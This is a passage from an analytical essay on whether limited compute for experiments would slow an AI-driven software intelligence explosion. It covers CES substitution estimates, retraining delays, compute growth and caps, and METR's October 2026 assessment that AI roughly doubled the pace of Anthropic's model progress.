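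The table shows the share that makes progress fastest and the resulting pace as a multiple of today's. Both are calculated using the CES formula with equal weights.

| Labour if AI researchers used every chip (M) | Best share at ρ = 0 | Pace | Best share at ρ = −0.4 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 50% | 1.6 | 34% | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 50% | 5 | 21% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 16 | 12% | 3.6 |

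If the AI researchers needed no chips, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 4.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4. Sharing the chips between researchers and experiments therefore halves the pace at ρ = 0 and reduces it by about a quarter at ρ = −0.4. The reduction is smaller in the second case because extra researchers soon add almost nothing, so the laboratory uses most of the chips for experiments.

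Sharing matters most at the beginning, when AI researchers are inefficient. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do as much as a few thousand people. For a laboratory that already employs a thousand researchers, that is less than the tenfold increase in the first row, and progress would hardly speed up. As better software lets each chip do more research, the lower rows of the table come to apply.

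### Training runs that take months

Even a laboratory that could run plenty of experiments would have to train each new generation of AI researchers, and training a leading model takes about three months. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concludes that this delay would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

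He reasons that a laboratory can use efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. He estimates that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time. One more doubling of efficiency is enough, because the laboratory can then train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios much more, because if one doubling would have been enough without it, two are needed with it. He also assumes that training time can keep shrinking, although training is a series of small corrections, each of which must wait for the one before.

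Eth and Davidson describe the same trade-off with a 30-fold efficiency gain. A laboratory could use a factor of 3 to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of 10 to train more capable models. They add that developers partly choose how long today's runs last, weighing the benefit of finishing early against the cost of chips. If progress were so fast that a model was out of date within months, developers would prefer much shorter runs. A laboratory could also improve its AI researchers without retraining them from scratch, through scaffolding, brief fine-tuning or changes to parts of an existing model.

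Davidson's simulations give a much larger delay. They start when AI takes over the research, with software already improving about ten times as fast as today, and end when the simulated capabilities become infinite. Real systems would reach some other limit first, but the simulations can still be compared by how long they take, which the table gives in months.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
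|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the explosion's duration here because training runs are still long when it begins, whereas the 20% estimate assumes the laboratory has been shortening them all along. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large. The simulations do not treat experiments as a separate input, so a laboratory that was also short of experiments would take even longer.

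### How far efficiency can improve

If algorithms were already close to the best possible, neither experiments nor training runs could become much cheaper. Part of Forethought's estimate of the room left, 6 to 16 factors of ten, comes from multiplying guesses about how learning could improve on the human brain's:

- The brain may have too little data for its size, which could be worth a factor of 10 to 100,000.
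- Better teaching material could be worth 3 to 300, and spending all of the learning time on relevant subjects 3 to 10.
- Computers avoid some physical constraints on brains, such as slow signals, for a factor of 3 to 100.
- Better learning algorithms could add 3 to 30, combining the best features of different human minds 3 to 10, and closer coordination between minds another 3 to 10.

The low guesses multiply to a gain of about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 14. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

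The most valuable item, the brain's apparent shortage of training data, is also one of the most doubtful. Chinchilla scaling implies training a language model on about 20 words or word-pieces of text per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 100 trillion or so connections as parameters and counts one piece of data per second over 30 years, about a billion in total. That is far too little data by the Chinchilla rule, but the rule describes language models, and Forethought accepts that the brain may follow a completely different one.

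The estimate is also about how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. The supply of experiments depends instead on how little compute it takes to train a model of a given capability. That amount could reach its lower limit much sooner, because even a small model needs enough examples to learn from.

Experience with other software is mixed. Eth and Davidson cite a study that tracked many kinds of algorithms over several decades on problems with large amounts of data. Close to half the kinds barely improved, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency. Language models have so far improved about as fast as that quarter, but their record covers gains of only a few factors of ten, well short of even Forethought's lower figure.

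The brain is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could find an equally efficient method with a fixed supply of chips, because evolution produced the brain through an immense number of trials.

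## What happens if compute keeps growing

Most of the calculations so far assume a fixed supply of chips, the strictest form of the fifth premise, though nobody expects the supply to stay fixed. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so this assumption causes little error if a takeoff lasts only months, as Eth and Davidson thought possible, but a large error if the takeoff lasts years.

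### How many chips would arrive during a takeoff

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, based on chip sales since 2022. Its newer estimate, in *Data Insights*, is 2.5-fold a year, based on sales since 2024. The table shows how much each rate would add to the supply.

| Length of takeoff | Supply at 2.5-fold a year | Supply at 3.3-fold a year |
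|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 36 times |

In the CES formula, doubling compute doubles the speed ceiling. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory with a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace would reach a ceiling of about 14 times after one year and nearly 90 times after three. A low initial ceiling therefore matters much less in a takeoff that lasts several years.

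The fifth premise seems right about which input grows faster, but the slower one, compute, is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Steady growth in compute also prevents the slowdown that a bottlenecked laboratory would otherwise face. If experiment compute grows at a constant rate, software efficiency eventually does too. With r = 1 and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, algorithms would become 2.5 times as efficient every year, even if extra researchers contributed nothing. In that case, progress would speed up only if compute growth sped up.

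### What limits the supply

Growth in compute has slowed. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Some suppliers are still expanding very fast. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

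Electricity is one limit. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Newer data centres get more computing from each watt. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity, so the power needed for a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. If all AI chips became more efficient at that rate while their total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need about 160 gigawatts by early 2031, or around a third of average electricity use in the United States.

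Money is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.1-gigawatt Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has a capital cost of $35 billion. At that price, expanding from 10 to 160 gigawatts would cost nearly $5 trillion. Investors could conceivably pay that over five years, but another five years of the same growth would cost about $80 trillion, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as running out of GDP. The growth of compute must slow unless AI makes the economy grow much faster or computing becomes much cheaper to build.

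Local opposition can stop projects well before that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition. Chips and the fast memory they use also come from specialised factories, so a sudden rise in demand raises prices long before it produces many more chips.

### How AI can pay for more chips

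The economic loop starts when a developer trains a better model and earns more from it. The developer spends the extra revenue on chips, which it uses to run more experiments, train larger models and run more AI researchers. The next model is better and earns still more. A single company can expand this way without much effect on the price of chips. If the whole industry tries it, chips become more expensive until factories can make enough to meet the demand.

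Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for acceleration to include this loop. Suppose AI systems do all the research, capability depends only on effective compute, and chip purchases rise in step with revenue. The condition then simplifies to

s + y + (y × r) > 1

Here s is the strength of the software loop, which has to exceed 1 on its own when chips are fixed. The number y is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The second term reflects revenue that pays for larger training runs. The third reflects revenue that pays for experiments and AI researchers to improve the algorithms.

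Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9% per ECI point, against the 15% needed on fixed inputs, so s is about 0.6. If r is 1, y must then exceed 0.2, so each doubling of effective compute must bring in at least 15% more revenue. Under an absolute compute bottleneck, where extra AI labour achieves nothing, s is zero and y must exceed 0.5, so each doubling must bring in at least 41% more revenue. Even a laboratory that gains nothing from more researchers could therefore see its progress accelerate if better AI earned enough to pay for more experiments.

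Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year for AI companies. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, each doubling of compute came with about 36% more revenue. That would be enough for acceleration in the first case, but not quite in the second. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that an explosion is near, thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his estimate means that s is between 0.1 and 0.2, the revenue figure is on the borderline.

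The 36% is probably too high. Revenue would have grown for some time even without better models, because more businesses were learning to use the existing ones. Revenue also cannot triple every year once AI companies account for a large part of the economy. And investors, rather than customers, still provide most of the money that laboratories spend, so chip purchases depend on what investors expect AI to earn. If the economic loop were already strong enough to cause acceleration, chip sales should eventually grow faster, but their growth rate hasn't risen since 2023.

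*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models the whole economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips might then help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find, even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause it alone.

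In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. A real economy would hit some other limit first, but the result shows how a little automation outside software can make up for a software feedback loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth alone. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That finding applies better to tasks that still need people than to experiments, which AI systems cannot run without chips.

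The economic loop is slower than the software loop because each round includes physical work. A developer can copy better software to all its chips almost at once, but to turn revenue into compute it must order chips, wait for them and find a powered building to put them in. Once existing chip factories are full, new ones are needed too, and they take about two years to build. The condition above shows only whether growth would accelerate, not how long that would take.

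### Explosions in software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three loops separately and gives rough odds that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

- In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms that run on existing chips. Forethought puts the odds at about 50%.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips, so factories produce more computing power for the same effort. The odds are about 65%.
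- In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI systems. The odds are about 80%.

These numbers are judgements, but the last one is highest for a good reason. Once machines can do all the work of making chips, factories, power plants and more machines, doubling all of them should roughly double output, even without new discoveries. Any improvement in technology then makes growth accelerate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same argument for the whole economy, where standard growth models generally become explosive once people can add labour by reinvesting output. Trammell and Korinek's review of research on the economics of advanced AI concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

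The compute-bottleneck argument applies only to the software loop. The other two loops increase the supply of compute, so they gradually ease the shortage of experiments. But they have their own delays. Engineers cannot fully test a chip design until a factory has made the chip, and the production loop also needs capable robots.

A software acceleration that stalled for lack of experiments could therefore resume later. The laboratory would still have very many capable AI researchers, and it could move them to chip design or factory planning if they could no longer achieve much in software. In that case, the bottleneck would lengthen the takeoff from months to years.

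### If compute growth slows

Growth in the supply of chips could also slow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete with a given reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

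In their model, experiment compute is the only input to research, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. The time horizon depends on both training compute and algorithms, so it also grows at a proportional rate. If the doubling time of compute rose from seven months to 14, the doubling time of the time horizon would eventually rise from seven months to 14 too. If research also depended on a separate supply of researchers that kept growing, growth in the time horizon would slow by less.

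The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts for compute up to 2030 and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they need happen after the slowdown. The projections use data only up to 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

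To test part of their model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. If their model is right, the time horizon should rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, although gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive. The comparison tests only the effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence for the assumption that makes the delays so long, which is that algorithms stop improving when experiments run short.

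*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons somewhat but developers partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. They can do this only if researchers can replace some of the experiments they lack the compute to run. The paper also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up progress before the one-month milestone.

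### What a cap on compute would do

The same disagreement affects what a government could achieve by limiting compute. Suppose it froze the total stock of AI chips at a time when algorithms were becoming three times as efficient every year. If labour could fully make up for the missing experiments and progress continued at the same rate, algorithms would be 27 times as efficient after three years and about 59,000 times after ten. If only experiments mattered and r were 1, they would be about 4 times as efficient after three years and 12 times after ten. The freeze would therefore limit AI much more in the second case, because it would also slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise quickly offset it.

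If the government limited only the size of individual training runs, the total supply of chips could keep growing. If that supply grew 2.5-fold a year, laboratories could run 2.5 times as many experiments of the maximum permitted size each year as they had the year before. Algorithms would therefore keep improving even if experiments were the bottleneck. To stop models from becoming more capable, the government would have to keep lowering the limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year.

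A freeze on the total stock of compute would also stop developers from using revenue to add more chips, whether or not experiments were the bottleneck, leaving only the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. A freeze might be easier to enforce than limits on many other technologies because a few companies own most of the compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

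But a freeze would work best if experiments were a severe bottleneck, and in that case a software intelligence explosion would be unlikely anyway. If AI researchers needed few experiments, an explosion would be more likely and a freeze would do less to prevent it. To guard against that case, a government would have to limit how laboratories used the chips they already had, including how many AI researchers they ran.

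## What the records of AI laboratories show

Nobody has tested the compute-bottleneck argument directly, because no government has frozen the supply of chips. But laboratories have given a good deal of their research work to AI. The argument predicts that this will raise researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done, far more than it raises the pace of progress, because the extra labour has to share the same limited supply of experiments.

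Anthropic's records fit this prediction but are weak evidence for a bottleneck. Its staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. With equal weights on labour and compute and a σ of 1, which implies no speed ceiling, a twelvefold rise in productivity would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Both sides therefore expect productivity to rise more than the speed of progress, but they disagree about how much more. Both the productivity figure and the METR estimate are also hard to measure precisely.

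### How much more researchers get done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain. He presented the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps them with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, eight times the code and an unchanged amount of other work give an uplift of

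8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

This figure barely changes if code and other work are complements or substitutes, because researchers can move their time between the two. If σ is 0.5, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast, and researchers now spend most of their time on other things. If σ is 2, coding need only be 4.8 times as fast, because researchers now spend most of their time on it. The uplift is 2.75 in one case and 2.91 in the other. (This σ concerns the tasks within a researcher's job, so it has no bearing on how well researchers can replace experiments.)

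Kwa's adjustments mostly lower the figure. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, counting only AI's help with coding.

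To convert uplift into progress, he borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. They put the uplift at four in the spring and, by October, at 12 for the company's best internal model. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, gives this as double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October number comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Staff voted with emoji, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

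In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that the earlier figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. He thought this very unlikely.

There are good reasons to agree with him. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although Kwa attributes part of that to inexperience. People also use AI for jobs they would never have thought worth doing by hand. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's staff survey in its review of the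 company's February risk report. It gave the Slack polls even less weight, calling them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The estimate of a doubled pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague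 without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the possible error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

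Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it also counts newer, unreleased models. Three of these models finished training between July and October, and they made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

METR combined the scores with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not surprise them. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

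### What caused the acceleration

METR started from a view close to the sceptics'. It thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates this part of the assessment into German. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An estimate near two times therefore counts against forecasts that AI labour would have little effect.

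METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Another researcher, Brinsa, reports that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Like Owen's 2024 interviews, this suggests that labour was the scarcer input until recently. It also means that each researcher now wants to run more experiments, so chips should become the scarcer input if the trend continues.

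Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that removing the evidence makes METR's work harder to verify. He defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

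Anthropic's August risk report gives some independent support, though it comes from the same company. The public version described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version put its central estimate of the speedup at just below a factor of two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure could exceed two. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

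In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

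### What the gap implies about substitution

The CES formula would give σ if the uplift and the change in pace were both known. If the 12-fold uplift and the doubled pace are taken at face value, equal weights give a σ of about 0.55, near the bottom of Oberfield and Raval's range for manufacturing. A value that low would strongly support the sceptics' view that limited compute will slow takeoff.

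But the doubled pace is for AI progress as a whole, while the formula is about software. Suppose that training compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, which matches Forethought's assumption that software accounts for half. Twice the old pace is four units. If training compute has kept growing at its old rate, it still contributes one unit, so software now contributes three. If AI caused 80% of the two-unit acceleration, total progress without AI would have been 2.4 units, including 1.4 from software. AI has therefore made software progress about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

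The table repeats this calculation for three estimates of the overall pace and gives the researcher uplift needed to produce each one.

| Overall pace | Software speed-up from AI | Uplift needed if ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 2.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.4 | no uplift is enough |
| 3 times | 2.8 | 7.7 | 10 | 16 | no uplift is enough |

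Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 fits the first row, whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. That estimate dates from the spring, so the uplift in October was probably higher. If the pace has doubled, finding ρ would require distinguishing an uplift of 4.6 from one of 6.4, but the available estimates range from about 2 to 12. Uncertainty about the pace matters much more than ρ does.

However, the lowest values of σ look doubtful. At ρ = −1, where σ is 0.5, the speed ceiling is 2, which is less than the speed-up in the second row. The manufacturing value of ρ, about −0.4, is not ruled out, because its ceiling is 5.7.

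The weight on compute matters too. If compute had a weight of 75%, as the broader estimate for OpenAI suggests, then even with σ at 1 it would take a 21-fold uplift to make software progress 2.1 times as fast, which is more than Anthropic's staff claim. Either compute has a lower weight at Anthropic, or progress has sped up by less than METR thinks, or something besides labour has improved. For example, AI may have made each experiment more informative, which would raise the ceiling.

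All these calculations assume that experiment compute followed its old trend. METR's public finding is about training compute, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company also began using more of its chips for experiments. If it did, AI labour contributed less than the table implies.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace does not show that progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips. Naam calculated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster research must be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is for that to happen.

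METR's figures show an acceleration, but they also give Naam's calculation some support. If AI has made software progress 2.1 times as fast, and this gain built up over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, each point added about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself only if each point added 15%, three times as much. Anthropic's newest internal models are presumably well above Opus 4.8. If the gain built up over 32 points instead, each point added about 2.4%, and the feedback would have to be about six times stronger, a factor within Naam's range.

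These figures are averages, and if the whole gain had come in the last five points, the loop would already be at the threshold. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, which suggests a recent rise, although the reports were emoji votes and are weak evidence. Naam's estimate therefore seems about right for the past year or two as a whole, but it could be too low for the most recent models.

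Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI can become central to building AI and still lose some of the benefit at every step. Kwa estimates how such losses accumulate. Engineers merge eight times as much code, which is about 4.4 times as much useful code after allowing for wordier programs. Researchers do other things besides coding, so their uplift is about 2. Progress also depends on compute, so an uplift of 2 makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. If the improvement shows up mainly in benchmark scores, the models' usefulness increases by even less.

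Only one of these losses comes from compute, so Lambert could be right about the loop even if chips were plentiful. But Burtsev's condition for acceleration can hold even when part of each gain is lost. If METR is right, enough of the gains survived at Anthropic to roughly double the pace, which is more than one would expect from Lambert's argument.

Some of the losses may also shrink. METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon. If AI took over more of the non-coding work, less would be lost at the third step in Kwa's chain. The loss from a fixed supply of experiments would remain and make up a larger share of the total.

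### Why growing compute hides the bottleneck

METR also looked for bottlenecks over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is the most direct evidence about experiment compute from anyone with access to a leading laboratory's records. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is "not confident" in its assessment.

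METR reported a lack of evidence, with low confidence, and warned that it may have missed something important. Mowshowitz reads too much into the finding when he concludes that there are no clear bottlenecks and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Even if the finding were well established, it would apply to a company whose compute is growing fast. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year. In his example, compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5, and the effective input to research becomes 5.1 times as large. Labour contributes a factor of 2 and compute a factor of about 2.5. If the company's supply of chips stopped growing, only labour's factor of 2 would remain, and new ideas would still get harder to find.

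New chips continued to offset that difficulty while AI labour was added, so Anthropic's records cannot show whether progress on a fixed stock of chips would have stayed at the new pace, kept accelerating or died down.

The money for chips has also been growing faster. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. He attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and now makes up a larger share of the total. A company with that much new revenue can overcome a shortage of experiments by buying more chips, as long as chips are available.

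### Readings that would tell more

A much larger uplift would make it easier to tell the values of ρ apart. With a hundred times the labour and equal weights, software progress would be more than twice as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.4, which should be visible even in rough data. If AI labour made software progress more than six times as fast while compute stayed on its old trend, the manufacturing estimate would be untenable. Overall progress would then be at least 3.5 times the old rate, assuming software used to provide half of it, and that is not far above the top of METR's plausible range. If AI labour grew another tenfold and the pace barely changed, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the sceptics' view.

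Such readings may come soon. Mowshowitz quotes a reply to METR's assessment in which Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data. Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks it could plausibly be close to fully automating that research by the end of the year.

Budgets could show a bottleneck earlier. As AI labour gets cheaper, experiments should take a growing share of research spending if labour and experiments are complements (σ < 1), a constant share if σ = 1, and a shrinking share if they are substitutes (σ > 1). To test this, outsiders would need to know how a laboratory divides its chips between running experiments and running AI researchers. METR had data on what Anthropic spends on running AI agents, but has not been able to publish the split. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, a separate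 question, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

A laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing while its AI labour kept increasing would be even more informative. A delayed data centre or a memory shortage could produce that situation by accident. Researchers would have to measure software progress separately, for example by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, because overall progress would slow anyway once training runs stopped growing. They would also need at least a year of data, because methods developed before the chip supply levelled off would keep improving new models for some time.

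McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks". A better estimate of the pace would narrow the rows of the table above. It would help little in estimating ρ unless Anthropic also disclosed how its experiment compute had grown, which is close to the kind of detail it asked METR to remove.
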